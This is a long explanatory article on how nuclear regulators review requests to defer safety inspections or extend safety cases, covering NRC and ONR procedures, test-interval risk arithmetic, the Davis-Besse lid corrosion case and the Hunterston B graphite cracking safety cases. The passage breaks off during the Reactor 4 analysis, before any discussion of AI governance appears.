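# How regulators review requests to postpone safety evaluations or extend safety cases, and what this offers AI governance

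## What does it mean to defer a safety evaluation or extend a safety case?

Companies that run nuclear reactors, airliners, railways, dams or offshore drilling rigs are legally required to keep them safe and to check at set times that they still are. These checks range from a test on one metal sample to the reassessment of a whole power station, which can take years. Operators sometimes ask for more time. A deferral is permission to carry out a required evaluation, inspection, test or upgrade later than the rule or the licence says. A safety-case extension is a new or revised argument for safety that covers operation beyond the period or limit that the earlier argument justified. Either way, the plant usually keeps running, and the regulator has to decide whether the existing evidence is good enough to cover the extra time.

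Nuclear power has the most explicit vocabulary, set out in licences and official guides. The licensee is the company that holds the permission to operate and bears the legal duty of safety.

### Why one evaluation is not enough

A safety evaluation applies to a plant as it was at the time, judged by what engineers knew then. Afterwards, steel and cables age, the operator may start to run the plant differently, and a chemical works may be built next to the site. Engineers' knowledge also changes, for example when an accident elsewhere exposes a weakness nobody had considered, or when researchers find a better way to calculate the effect of a flood.

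For these reasons the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which publishes international safety standards, recommends a full reassessment about every ten years. Its standard guide is *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), known as SSG-25. A periodic safety review covers every important aspect of safety and measures the plant against both current standards and those in force when construction finished. In a draft revision sent to member states for comment, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, the IAEA divides the work into 14 "safety factors", from the condition of the equipment to staffing and emergency planning, and asks the operator to combine the findings into one overall judgement. The review should take no more than three years. It ends with a list of improvements, a timetable for them, and a conclusion about safety for the period until the next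 review.

The IAEA justifies a ten-year interval between safety reviews by pointing to ten kinds of change that are likely within that time. For example, small modifications that are each acceptable alone can together make a plant less safe or its safety documents hard to use, and experienced staff leave. The IAEA warns that a longer interval could delay the discovery of important problems and lose the direct knowledge that people gained in the previous review. The interval is therefore a judgement about how fast things change. A reactor does not suddenly become less safe when the ten years end, so it is hard to call a short delay dangerous and just as hard to refuse the next one.

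The IAEA also accepts that some countries do not carry out the ten-year review. They instead assess issues as they arise, and can reach the same result if their assessments are broad, frequent and rigorous enough.

### Safety cases and rulebooks

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, in stated conditions, for a stated period. For example, the safety case for a reactor's pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel, might conclude that the steel will stay tough enough for thirty years. The argument would rest on tests of the steel, a calculation of the radiation it will absorb, and a commitment to inspect the welds at intervals. Because the inspections are premises of the argument, delaying one leaves the argument incomplete until other evidence takes its place.

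In Britain the safety case is a legal requirement. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site licence. Condition 14, as printed in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), requires the licensee to have arrangements for producing documents that justify safety from design through to decommissioning. Condition 15 requires the licensee to reassess those documents periodically and systematically. In its guide for inspectors, *LC 15*, ONR expects several layers of review: short ones every year or at each planned shutdown, a full one roughly every ten years that covers the rest of the plant's life, and an exceptional one after an incident. A completed review, with an approved action plan, revalidates the safety case until the next review falls due, which gives the case something close to an expiry date.

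Under this system the operator carries the burden of proof. Most of the British conditions set goals and leave the specifics to the company, according to ONR's *LC 6* (2025), which is written for inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally relied more on detailed rules, though this is changing. An American reactor licence includes "technical specifications", which list equipment that must work and how long the plant may run without it. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, calls the two older American licensing routes prescriptive. It contrasts them with a voluntary third route, which the NRC affirmed in March 2026, in which applicants propose their own measures of risk and show that the design meets them.

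The difference between the British and American systems affects how operators ask for more time. A British operator has to show that the argument for safety still holds, while an American one often has to show that it deserves relief from a specific requirement, which may be easier or harder depending on how well the requirement fits the plant. Both systems have critics. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* reports that a British review of nuclear regulation found the sector overly cautious about risk and recommended simpler safety cases that licensees can use. It adds that safety cases will still need enough technical detail to satisfy ONR.

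### Four requests that look alike

The simplest request is for a later inspection or test. Reactor operators keep capsules of sample steel inside the pressure vessel and withdraw them on a schedule to measure how brittle radiation has made the metal. Mothers for Peace (2024), a local group, went to court to contest the NRC's decisions to extend the schedule for one capsule at Diablo Canyon in California. When a test is postponed, the operator relies on older measurements and a prediction, but everyone knows which measurement is missing.

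Postponing a full review leaves a less clearly defined gap. Much of a periodic review's value comes from finding problems nobody was looking for, so nobody can say in advance what a postponed review would have found.

When an operator asks to postpone a safety upgrade, the shortfall is already known, and the operator is asking to keep running with it for longer. In the early 1980s, American nuclear plant owners had to prove that their electrical equipment would survive the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. The rule, still printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), replaced a June 1982 deadline with a later schedule and allowed extensions beyond 30 November 1985. Owners who discovered a significant problem had 60 days to notify the regulator that they might need an extension.

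An operator may also ask to extend an existing safety case. This means running past the point where the old argument stops, so the operator has to supply a new argument for the added years. The IAEA treats the periodic review as a way to handle such requests, whether the limit comes from the licence or from an earlier safety evaluation. In Britain, the licence classes a change to a safety case as a "modification", just like a change to the plant, and ONR expects the licensee to manage it through the same kind of controls.

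A single request can involve more than one of these. If the safety case assumes a weld inspection every three years, a request to inspect in the fourth year is also a request to change the safety case, even if the operator presents it as a scheduling matter.

### From application to expiry

In Britain, the licensee writes the justification for a request. Matters that the licence or ONR specifies go first to the licensee's nuclear safety committee, which must have at least seven members, at least one of them independent of the licensee's operation. The committee only advises, but a licensee that intends to reject its advice must tell ONR and give reasons.

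*Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) describes what ONR staff do next. They first decide whether the request needs a regulatory decision. They then choose how closely to examine it based on the hazard, the novelty of the proposal, the safety margin (the distance between the expected state of the system and the state at which safety is no longer shown), how far the plan relies on people acting correctly, and the regulatory history. Specialist inspectors examine a sample of the evidence, on paper and on site. The staff propose a decision on whether the company's claim is adequate, colleagues challenge the proposed decision, and ONR issues the formal answer.

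Inspectors sample the operator's analysis rather than redo it, and they depend on the operator's competence and candour for the parts they don't check.

ONR may revise or withdraw an approval or consent after granting it. It can also impose a hold point, a step that the operator may not pass until ONR gives written consent. If a temporary permission expires before the operator has finished the work or obtained a further permission, the original requirement applies again, and the operator may have to shut down.

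### The legal forms

The legal form of a request matters most in the United States, because it determines what the NRC must find and whether outsiders get a say.

Schedule approval is the lightest form of review. For the steel capsules, the operator submits a proposed withdrawal schedule with a technical justification and may not use it before approval, according to the copy of the rule at CustomsMobile. The NRC (1997) told reactor owners in a letter that if a new schedule conforms to the technical standard cited in the rule, its staff only verify that it does. Otherwise, the NRC treats the change as a licence amendment, with public notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A licensing board had wanted every schedule change to go through the amendment process, but the Commission overruled it in 1996, reasoning that an operator who stays within the standard does nothing that its licence did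 not already allow.

A licence amendment changes the licence itself. The NRC may grant one when it has reasonable assurance that the change will not endanger public health and safety. The operator sends in its own analysis of the hazards with the application, as the copy of the procedure at FindLaw shows. The NRC can then make a finding of "no significant hazards consideration". For that, under the eCFR's *§ 50.92 Issuance of amendment* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations), the change must not:

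- significantly raise the probability or the consequences of an accident that earlier analyses covered,
- create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or
- significantly reduce a margin of safety.

This mainly affects when a hearing takes place, although it sounds like a verdict on safety. After a court held in *Sholly v. NRC* that the agency had wrongly denied people the chance of a hearing beforehand, the NRC established its authority to put an amendment into effect while a hearing request is pending and hold the hearing afterwards. If a deferral lasts only a few months, a hearing afterwards may come too late to change anything.

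An exemption leaves the rule in place and frees one party from it. Under the eCFR's *§ 50.12 Specific exemptions*, the NRC must find that the exemption is lawful, poses no undue risk to the public and is consistent with the common defence and security. It must also find at least one "special circumstance". One is that the relief is only temporary and the licensee has made good-faith efforts to comply, which fits many requests for delay. Another is that the rule would not serve its purpose in the particular case. Undue hardship also counts, as do costs well above those the NRC contemplated when it adopted the rule, but the finding on risk is still required. Since 29 April 2026, many exemptions and some delays in putting new requirements into effect no longer need an environmental assessment, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine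 Licensing Actions*. The change does not cover extensions of a licence's term.

The last form is a decision not to enforce, in which the NRC accepts that the operator will violate its licence and agrees to take no action over it for a short, fixed time. The NRC's manual, *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), limits this to unexpected, temporary breaches of technical specifications or other licence conditions. It excludes breaches of the regulations themselves and planned maintenance. There must be too little time to amend the licence, even through an emergency amendment, which the NRC can issue without prior public notice. The operator has to show that it understands the cause, that it could not reasonably have avoided the situation, and that temporary safeguards will keep the calculated added risk within the range of ordinary maintenance work. The NRC and the operator usually discuss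 the request on a recorded telephone line, and a written request is due within two working days of the call. Requests for more than five days should be rare. The NRC can end the arrangement early for any reason, and it may still penalise the operator for whatever caused the problem.

British law has no equivalent set of four. ONR can give or withhold formal consents and approvals, and it can direct a licensee to carry out a review within a set period. It rarely uses that last power, and notes that most periodic reviews run under powers it derives from the licensee's own written arrangements.

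### Why operators ask for time

Some reasons for deferral are good. Many inspections require a shutdown, which carries its own risk. NRC staff consider a reactor safest when it is either fully shut down or running at power, and moving between the two can raise the risk. A deadline that forces a reactor through that transition for a minor test may reduce safety overall. During a severe storm, an unplanned shutdown can also weaken an electricity grid that is already under strain.

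Inspectors who work close to irradiated equipment are exposed to radiation, and one of the laws ONR lists as governing its work requires British employers to limit that exposure so far as is reasonably practicable. An operator can therefore fairly argue for combining two inspections into one to reduce exposure. It can also argue for waiting until a better instrument is ready, but that argument could justify delaying indefinitely, because better instruments are always being developed.

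The operator also earns money by continuing to run. This does not make a request improper, but a shutdown that carries safety risk also stops the income, so the operator tends to have both a safety reason and a commercial reason to avoid it. A regulator cannot easily separate the two by asking about motives. The NRC rules out enforcement discretion for "operational expediency", and it checks whether the operator raised the problem early and tried to get an amendment while there was still time. Knowing about the problem beforehand does not by itself disqualify a licensee, but one that watched a pump decline for months and asks for relief on the day it fails will have trouble showing that it could not have avoided the situation.

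## How much risk does a delay add, and can the calculation be trusted?

The regulator has to decide how much danger a delay adds. For equipment that sits idle until an emergency, a short formula gives a first estimate. For a whole reactor, engineers need far larger calculations, though a delay enters them in much the same way. The arithmetic is simple in both cases, but the result is only as good as the engineers' inputs. Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, is a well-documented test of such calculations. The NRC let its operator postpone an inspection by 47 days in the winter of 2001–02, and workers then found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor.

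### A pump that nobody has tried lately

Suppose a backup pump sits idle between tests. If it breaks during that time, nobody notices until the next test or emergency. Engineers describe its reliability with a failure rate, λ (lambda), which is roughly the chance that it breaks in any one hour.

If λ is small and constant, the chance that the pump is already broken t hours after a successful test is about λt. This chance rises linearly from zero just after the test to about λT just before the next one, where T is the number of hours between tests. Its average is half its final value, so the pump's average unavailability, the fraction of time for which it would fail if called on, is about **λT/2**.

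Suppose a pump fails at a rate of 0.00001 per hour (one failure in 100,000 hours) and is tested every 2,190 hours (three months). Then λT is 0.0219 and the average unavailability is 1.1%. Testing every six months doubles this to 2.2%, because the risk from a single pump grows in proportion to the test interval.

The risk grows faster with delay when two pumps back each other up. If the crew tests both on the same day and the pumps fail independently, the chance that both are broken t hours later is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3, or about 1 in 6,000, over the three-month interval. Doubling the interval quadruples that average. The true figure is higher if one fault can disable both pumps.

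The formula also depends on the test finding every fault and doing no harm, and on repairs taking no time. Real tests wear machinery and take it out of service for a while, so testing less often can be safer.

The assumption most likely to fail during a long delay is that the failure rate, λ, stays constant. Suppose mechanics overhaul the pump at each test, which resets its failure rate to 0.00001 per hour, and the rate then climbs steadily to twice that after 2,190 hours and three times that after 4,380. The average unavailability is about 1.5% with tests every three months and about 3.6% with tests every six. The constant-rate formula would have given 2.2% for the longer interval. Doubling the interval multiplies the risk by two and a half because the pump is most likely to break in the added months. If the crew only starts the pump and renews nothing, the rate keeps climbing from one interval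 to the next. A run of passed tests early in the pump's life is then poor evidence of how reliable it will be later, and the same is true of parts with cracks that grow with use.

### The cost of being late once

Asking to run one test late is different from asking to lengthen the interval permanently. Suppose the operator carries out one three-monthly test a month late. An on-time test would have reset the chance of a hidden failure to zero, and the chance would then have started climbing again. Without that test, it keeps climbing from 2.2%, so throughout the extra month it is 2.2 percentage points higher than it would have been.

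Most of that loss is recovered if the next test stays on its original date, because the following interval is a month shorter. Over the two intervals, the expected time the pump is broken rises from 48 hours to 53. If every interval becomes a month longer instead, average unavailability rises by a third and stays there. A regulator who grants one late test should therefore care a good deal about whether the later dates move too.

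For a whole reactor, engineers use a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways in which an accident could start, estimate how often each would happen, and multiply by the chance that the safeguards fail. Adding up the sequences that end in serious damage to the fuel gives the core damage frequency, the estimated chance per year of such damage. The risk of a one-off delay is then:

added probability = increase in core damage frequency × length of the delay in years

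If an overdue inspection raises the frequency by 1 in 100,000 per year and the delay lasts 47 days, or 0.13 of a year, the added probability is about 1.3 in a million. Multiplying the added frequency by the length of the delay gives the added probability, just as multiplying speed by time gives distance. The two are easy to confuse because both are small numbers and are often written without units.

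### What the NRC accepts

The NRC has limits for each kind of number. They appear in GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation of Davis-Besse by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers changes to a plant's licence and sorts them by how much they raise the core damage frequency:

- At 1 in a million per year or less, the NRC would generally consider the change without asking for more analysis.
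- Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year, it would consider the change but want more analysis.
- At 1 in 100,000 per year or more, it would generally refuse.

Regulatory Guide 1.177 covers requests to relax a licence's technical specifications. It treats an increase of more than 5 in 10 million in the probability of core damage as unacceptable. NRC (2004), the agency's written reply to the auditors, explains that this limit applies only to how long equipment may be out of service and is meant to prevent very high risks that last a few hours. For example, a core damage frequency of 1 in 1,000 per year for five hours gives a probability of about 6 in 10 million, which is close to the limit.

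The risk calculation is only part of the test in Guide 1.174, which has five principles. A change should comply with existing rules, preserve several independent layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins and add little to the core damage frequency, and the operator should monitor its effects. GAO complained that the guide does not explain how to apply the principles, whether any matters more than the others, or what should happen if a plant fails some of them.

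The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations, and its chairman expects the work to run well into 2027. *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026) reports changes to the rules on environmental reviews, radiation protection and very small reactors, but none to these limits. Both guides are guidance rather than regulations, so a new regulation would not automatically change them, though the NRC could revise them too.

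### How Davis-Besse got seven more weeks

The NRC's concern began at another plant, Oconee Unit 3 in South Carolina, where workers found small deposits of boric acid around nine of the 69 nozzles in the reactor's lid in February 2001. The nozzles are metal tubes that hold the drive mechanisms for the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction, so a deposit on the outside suggests a leak.

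When the crew started repairs, they found that some cracks ran around the tube instead of along it. A lengthwise crack lets water seep out, but one that runs far enough around can break the tube. The pressure inside the reactor would then eject the tube, and coolant would escape through the hole. *Revised Davis Besse Order*, an unfinished draft from November 2001 by Strosnider, an NRC manager, puts the leaks at Oconee at less than a gallon a year. The plant's leak detectors could not pick up a leak that small.

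On 3 August 2001 the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all reactors of this type. It asked those with the most vulnerable nozzles, including Davis-Besse, to inspect every nozzle by 31 December or give technical reasons for a later date. The NRC chose that deadline because it wanted information quickly and plants needed time to arrange people and equipment. Nobody had calculated that the nozzles would become unsafe after that date.

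FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, asked to wait until the end of March 2002, when it planned to shut down for refuelling anyway. It pointed to earlier remote-camera inspections, which had covered 65 of the 69 nozzles in 1996, 50 in 1998 and 45 in 2000. The company said boric acid from leaks elsewhere had hidden the rest. Four nozzles had never had a visual inspection. The six other plants from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had all found leaking, cracked nozzles, and three had found the more dangerous kind of crack.

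By mid-September, NRC staff had concluded that Davis-Besse failed four of the five principles. It met only the one about complying with existing rules, which were part of the problem because they let inspectors leave the insulation on the lid and miss small leaks. In November the staff drafted an order that would have required the plant to shut down by 31 December. In his covering email, Strosnider acknowledged "the issue associated with setting a date" instead of requiring an immediate shutdown. It was hard to explain why a plant whose lid might fail was safe enough to run for several more weeks but not for a day past the deadline.

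The draft went to the NRC's commissioners on 21 November. At the end of the month, according to GAO, NRC officials told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. NRC's *Status of the Staff's Review of FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company's (FENOC's) Bulletin* lists most of what FirstEnergy offered. The company would shut down on 16 February 2002 for the full inspection. Until then, it would run the reactor at a lower temperature to slow the cracking, keep as many of its backup safety systems available as possible, give operators extra training for a loss of coolant, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling by hand if a nozzle broke.

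The NRC formally accepted the compromise on 4 December. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a critique published by anti-nuclear campaigners, contrasts this quick agreement with the longer deliberation behind the order it replaced.

Some of the commitments were weaker than they looked. The temperature fell from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, and one NRC official, who called the measures "window dressing", told GAO that such a small drop over seven weeks would do little to slow a crack. NRC staff did expect the operator assigned to emergency cooling to reduce the risk significantly, but they believed this person would have no other duties. After approving the delay, they learned that FirstEnergy had meant to add the task to somebody's regular job.

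### What the workers found

Davis-Besse shut down on 16 February as agreed. On 27 February FirstEnergy told the NRC that three nozzles had cracks running through the metal. According to the agency's on-site inspection team (NRC, 2002), a crew was repairing one of these nozzles on 5 March when their machine unexpectedly turned 15 degrees. The nozzle had tilted and come to rest against its neighbour because part of the steel that should have held it was gone.

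The next day workers removed the nozzle, washed off the boric acid and saw a cavity five to seven inches long and four to five inches wide. Acid had eaten through the full 6.6 inches of structural steel. Only the stainless-steel lining remained, between a quarter and three-eighths of an inch thick, and it had bulged outward under pressure. The designers had added the lining to resist corrosion and had not counted on it to hold pressure. If the lining had given way, the reactor would have lost coolant, and the fuel would probably have melted if the emergency systems had also failed. The plant stayed shut for two years.

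### One number, compared with two different limits

NRC staff put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss-of-coolant accident at about 1 in 50 per year. For the chance that such an accident would then damage the core, they used FirstEnergy's figure of about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives an increase in core damage frequency of 5.4 in 100,000 per year.

By the NRC's own figures, that increase roughly doubled the plant's risk for as long as the reactor ran with the nozzles uninspected, since the baseline estimate for the entire plant was between 4 and 6.6 in 100,000 per year. The increase was also more than five times the level at which the NRC would generally refuse a licence change. To get under that level, staff would have had to show that a nozzle would break less often than about once in 270 years, but they had estimated once in 50 years.

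The delay lasted 47 days beyond the deadline. At 5.4 in 100,000 per year, that comes to about 7 in a million. The NRC arrived at 5 in a million, or 1 in 200,000, because it rounded 47 days down to a tenth of a year and then, it told GAO, lowered the result from 5.4 to 5 in a million to allow for uncertainty. The second adjustment is strange, since uncertainty about a danger is seldom a reason to lower the estimate of it, but it hardly changes the answer.

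The auditors and the NRC therefore agreed on the probability that the delay added but disagreed about what to compare it with. NRC staff maintained that the figure of 5.4 in 100,000 was only an intermediate step, because it described a full year of operation that nobody had proposed. They argued that seven weeks of extra risk, averaged over the whole year, raised the core damage frequency by only 5 in a million per year, which falls in the guide's middle band.

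GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, rejected the averaging. They compared it to a driver claiming an average speed of 10 miles per hour after driving at 100 for a tenth of the time and keeping the car in the garage for the rest. By the same method, they added, the NRC could make the risk vanish by averaging it over ten years.

The NRC's figure of "5 in a million per year" already allows for the delay's short duration, but readers may miss this because of the words "per year". If they multiply the figure by 47 days, they count the time twice and conclude that the delay added a risk of only about 6 in 10 million, which is about ten times too low. The correct calculation multiplies 5 in 100,000 per year by 47 days, which gives about 6 in a million.

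| Measure | Davis-Besse estimate | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in core damage frequency while the plant ran | 5.4 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 per year (Guide 1.174) | Over five times the limit |
| The same increase averaged over a year | 5 in a million per year | 1 in 100,000 per year (Guide 1.174) | Within the limit, in the band that needs more analysis |
| Added probability over the delay | 5 in a million | 5 in 10 million (Guide 1.177) | Ten times the limit |

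The NRC was right that seven weeks of operation is less dangerous than a year of it. The clearest way to account for the shorter period is to calculate the probability over those seven weeks and compare it with a limit on probability, and the delay exceeded the limit in Guide 1.177. NRC staff called that limit irrelevant because it covers equipment outages. That is a fair point about its scope, but it leaves no limit designed for postponed inspections. NRC officials also told GAO that the agency had at times allowed much higher risks at other plants.

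The records from 2001 count against the NRC's later account. In a 2004 letter, the agency called the claim that its estimate exceeded generally accepted levels "not factually correct". But after the meeting of 28 November 2001, NRC staff drafted a status note saying that FirstEnergy's own estimates ranged from acceptable values to one that the agency would not normally permit. In one draft, they conceded that the risk could exceed the normal guidelines but judged that it would still not be "undue". GAO found no trace of the annual-average calculation before February 2004, by which time its consultants had already challenged the estimate.

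A chance of 1 in 200,000 is still small, and a regulator could reasonably accept it for a good enough reason. GAO did not necessarily question the decision, given what the NRC knew at the time. It criticised the NRC for not analysing the uncertainty, which the consultants thought was large enough to make the estimate's value questionable. One NRC official who knew the cracking data agreed that they were too limited for a good probabilistic decision, and he had wanted the plant shut by the end of December.

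### The dispute over the decision

The NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency from within, published five findings on 30 December 2002. Nine days later, NRC chairman Meserve replied on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003). He accepted part of one finding and called the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

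The Inspector General's most damaging finding was that the delay was driven "in large part" by a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. Meserve answered that safety had come first. He wrote that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that no significant safety concern ruled out running the plant until 16 February, and that the bulletin had always allowed an operator to justify a later date. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the charge about motive. Its interviews suggest that the staff had more reservations than Meserve implied. Some were worried about continued operation, although none told management that the cracks were likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle.

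The Inspector General also found that the NRC had come to require absolute proof of danger before it would shut a plant. Any leak through the reactor's pressure boundary violates the technical specifications, and there was good reason to expect one. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, quotes an internal NRC message of 8 November 2001 in which a FirstEnergy vice president admitted a "high likelihood" of leaks. But the NRC believed it could not order a shutdown for a violation nobody had seen. GAO called this a Catch-22, because only an inspection could supply the proof and an inspection required a shutdown.

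Meserve replied that the draft order relied on a potential hazard, which needed no such proof, and that the NRC would certainly have issued it if FirstEnergy had failed to make its case. But the director of the NRC's reactor office had told the Inspector General that he never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. Meserve wrote that no senior staff member remembered the director raising such doubts. There is no proper record of the deliberations, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

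Meserve's strongest argument was that it was unfair to condemn a decision about cracks because of corrosion the staff did not know about. The staff had judged the danger from cracked nozzles, and the inspection supported their judgement. The cracks were within the predicted range, and none posed an immediate hazard. The only crack running around a nozzle went about halfway through the metal. This argument has some force as a defence of the people involved, but it is a poor defence of the calculation, which gave a reasonable answer about broken nozzles but left out the acid corroding the lid beside them.

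### Three separate faults

**The operator gave the regulator incomplete information.** NRC staff said they had understood that FirstEnergy had worked to clear boric acid off the lid during earlier shutdowns. An internal NRC review later found that the company's response to the bulletin did not match other information about the plant. The review concluded that the NRC might have found the damage a few months sooner if it had had accurate information in autumn 2001. When GAO reported in May 2004, a federal grand jury was examining whether the company had deliberately misled the agency, according to CBS News' *Nuke Plant Risk Miscalculated?*.

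Operators have a legal duty to give the NRC complete and accurate information, and NRC staff objected that GAO had given this duty too little weight. But the NRC's own inspectors at the plant had seen warning signs, including boric acid on the lid and clogged filters in the air monitors, without recognising what they meant. When staff prepared the risk estimate, they judged the records of the 1998 and 2000 inspections so poor that they gave FirstEnergy no credit for the inspections. This raised the estimate, but it did not prompt anyone to ask what might be under the deposits.

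**The regulator did not write down its reasons.** The NRC's guidance required a record detailed enough for outsiders to scrutinise the decision. GAO found no record of the meeting at which officials agreed to the delay, and no analysis of how FirstEnergy's commitments changed the staff's finding that the plant failed most of the five principles. The NRC sent the company its written assessment a year later, after the cavity had been discovered. Meserve conceded this point and ordered changes.

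Better records might have exposed the weak points in the reasoning in time to act, though they would not have revealed the hole. Staff would have had to explain which limit they were using, and somebody might have checked what the operator assigned to emergency cooling would be doing. Some officials told GAO they had relied heavily on the risk estimate, while one said he had ignored it.

**The NRC's calculation left out corrosion of the lid, which was the failure that was happening.** It modelled only one sequence, in which a crack grows around a nozzle, the nozzle breaks off and coolant escapes. Staff assumed that leaking water would flash into steam and leave dry boric acid, which does little harm to steel. They had some evidence for this, since only small, dry deposits and no corrosion had been found at the sister plants with leaking nozzles.

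There was also evidence against it. In 1987 two plants found significant corrosion on their reactor lids, and an industry study that year concluded that concentrated boric acid could eat away up to four inches of steel a year. French regulators took the danger more seriously and required extensive inspections. In 1994 NRC staff concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but they set the problem aside as a long-term one because some analyses suggested the damage would take six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength. The NRC inspection team found that the reactor owners' group had also assumed a corrosion rate well below the apparent rate at Davis-Besse.

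An uncertainty analysis of the crack model would probably not have revealed that corrosion was missing, because it would only have put a wide margin around the chance that a nozzle breaks. Someone had to ask what else a leak could do, or look at the bare metal, to catch the omission.

NRC staff pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have uncovered the same cavity, because the corrosion had been under way for years. The official delay meant that the reactor ran for seven more weeks with little more than the lining to hold the pressure. For over a decade, mainly to save money, FirstEnergy had also put off a change to the structure above the lid that would have let its staff inspect and clean the nozzles properly. It had never asked the NRC for more time to make that change.

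## How can a safety case be extended for a part that is deteriorating?

The core of a British advanced gas-cooled reactor is a stack of graphite bricks that shrink and crack after years of radiation, and it cannot be replaced. EDF, which runs the reactors, therefore has to show that a core is still safe to run even though its condition has worsened, rather than ask for time until a repair. ONR accepted two such arguments for Hunterston B, a power station in Scotland, one in 2019 for about four months of operation and one in 2020 for about six.

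### Why cracks matter

Hunterston B's two reactors, Reactor 3 and Reactor 4, each had around 3,000 graphite fuel bricks, according to ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020). The bricks stood in columns, and keys fitted into slots called keyways held neighbouring columns in line. Fuel hung in channels through the bricks. Control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the nuclear reaction, moved in separate channels between the columns.

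Cracks start at the keyways, where stress concentrates, and can run the full height of a brick. ONR considers that a brick with a single crack open by up to 6 mm behaves much like an intact one. But as cracks widen and bricks split into pieces, the bricks can shift and bend the channels. A control rod has joints that let it follow a gentle bend, but it could stick in a sharp one.

An earthquake is the hardest case, because the shaking can break keys and distort the channels just when the reactor has to shut down. EDF has to allow for an earthquake so severe that it occurs only about once in 10,000 years. Twelve of the 81 rods in each Hunterston B reactor were extra flexible and could shut the reactor down without the others, and a nitrogen system could then keep it shut down. EDF treated the flexible rods and the nitrogen as a backup, and its safety case assumed that every rod would go in.

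Cracked bricks also shed pieces of graphite, which can block the gas that cools the fuel or snag the fuel when operators move it.

### The method

ONR's *Fault Studies Assessment of the Hunterston B R4 Return to Service Safety* (2019) describes EDF's approach. EDF shuts the reactor down and examines the inside of a sample of fuel channels, normally about a tenth of them. A statistical program called CrackSim uses the sample to estimate how many bricks in the whole core have cracked, and how many will have cracked by the end of the period that EDF wants. EDF uses a figure high enough that it is 99.9% confident the true number will not exceed it. Separately, its engineers model cores with far more damage to find out how much cracking a reactor could have and still shut down in an earthquake.

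ONR's *EC 371321 / 371221 Long Term KWR Cracking Safety Case Graphite Assessment* (2024), on the Heysham 2 and Torness power stations, defines two terms. The **damage tolerance boundary** is the most damaged state of the core for which EDF believes it has shown, with sufficient confidence, that every control rod will always insert fully. The **justified period of safe operation** is how long the core will keep an adequate margin to that boundary. At Hunterston B, ONR permitted one such period at a time, after which EDF had to inspect again and make a new case to continue.

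The boundary marks the limit of what EDF has demonstrated, not necessarily the point at which rods would start to stick. EDF can therefore raise it with a better analysis, even though the core has deteriorated. That is legitimate if the old analysis was too cautious, but it also gives the company a reason to keep refining its model until the boundary is high enough.

ONR's permission lasts until the reactor has produced a set amount of energy, because running the reactor ages the graphite. Time spent idle does not count towards the limit. Energy output is an imperfect measure of the graphite's condition, though. While Reactor 3 stood idle in 2018, EDF found a full-height crack in a brick that had been intact a few months earlier. EDF argued that bricks are more likely to crack in a cold, shut-down reactor, when the control rods are already in.

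### Reactor 3 exceeds its allowance

Until 2018, both reactors had two main limits on the number of cracked bricks, rather than the number of cracks. The operational allowance, the most EDF was supposed to reach before the next inspection, was 350. The demonstrated tolerance, earlier called the "currently established damage tolerance level", was 700.

Before it inspected Reactor 3 in March 2018, EDF sorted the possible results into three "routes" and told ONR what it would do in each case. If the cracking matched expectations, the reactor would run until September. If it matched only broadly, the reactor might run for less time. If EDF found more than 13 new cracked bricks in its representative sample, it would need a new safety case. EDF found 25, and because it had set the threshold beforehand, it could hardly argue that this was close enough, so it kept the reactor shut.

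Eleven of the 25 bricks had cracked because a crack in a neighbouring brick opened and put stress on them. EDF's predictions had not included this "induced" cracking. After inspecting three times as many channels as usual, EDF estimated that up to 505 bricks in the core were cracked, with a middle estimate of 377. The reactor had probably passed its allowance while it was running, and nobody knew until the inspection. The number of cracked bricks was still well below the 700 that EDF had shown to be tolerable, so the gap between the two limits had been large enough to cover the unpredicted cracking.

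### New limits for Reactor 4

Reactor 4 was about nine months younger than Reactor 3. In October 2018 EDF inspected 34 of its 308 fuel channels, found 36 cracked bricks, and estimated that the whole core had at most 319. That was within the allowance of 350, but the reactor would soon exceed it. EDF asked to run for about four months with an allowance of 700 and a tolerance of 1,331, according to ONR's *Return to service safety case for Reactor 4 following core inspection results* (2019). The tolerance of 1,331 represents every fuel brick in five layers of the core's central region, plus a fifth of those in a sixth layer. EDF predicted up to 467 cracked bricks at the end of the four months, or up to 589 under different assumptions.

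EDF justified the higher limits with new analysis of how the core would behave in an earthquake, rather than with any physical change. Its engineers score each control-rod channel by how far the rod would have to bend to fit through it, as a fraction of the most the rod can bend. A straight channel scores 0, and at a score of 1 the rod might no longer fit.

EDF first changed how its model handled keys that break, which ONR had told it to improve before asking for higher limits. The old model ran through the whole earthquake three times and removed some of the overloaded connections between runs, so connections went on holding after they should have failed. The new "runtime damage" method removes each connection as soon as it becomes overloaded, which is more realistic but made the results worse. In a few cases the most distorted channel scored above 1, and one reached 1.54.

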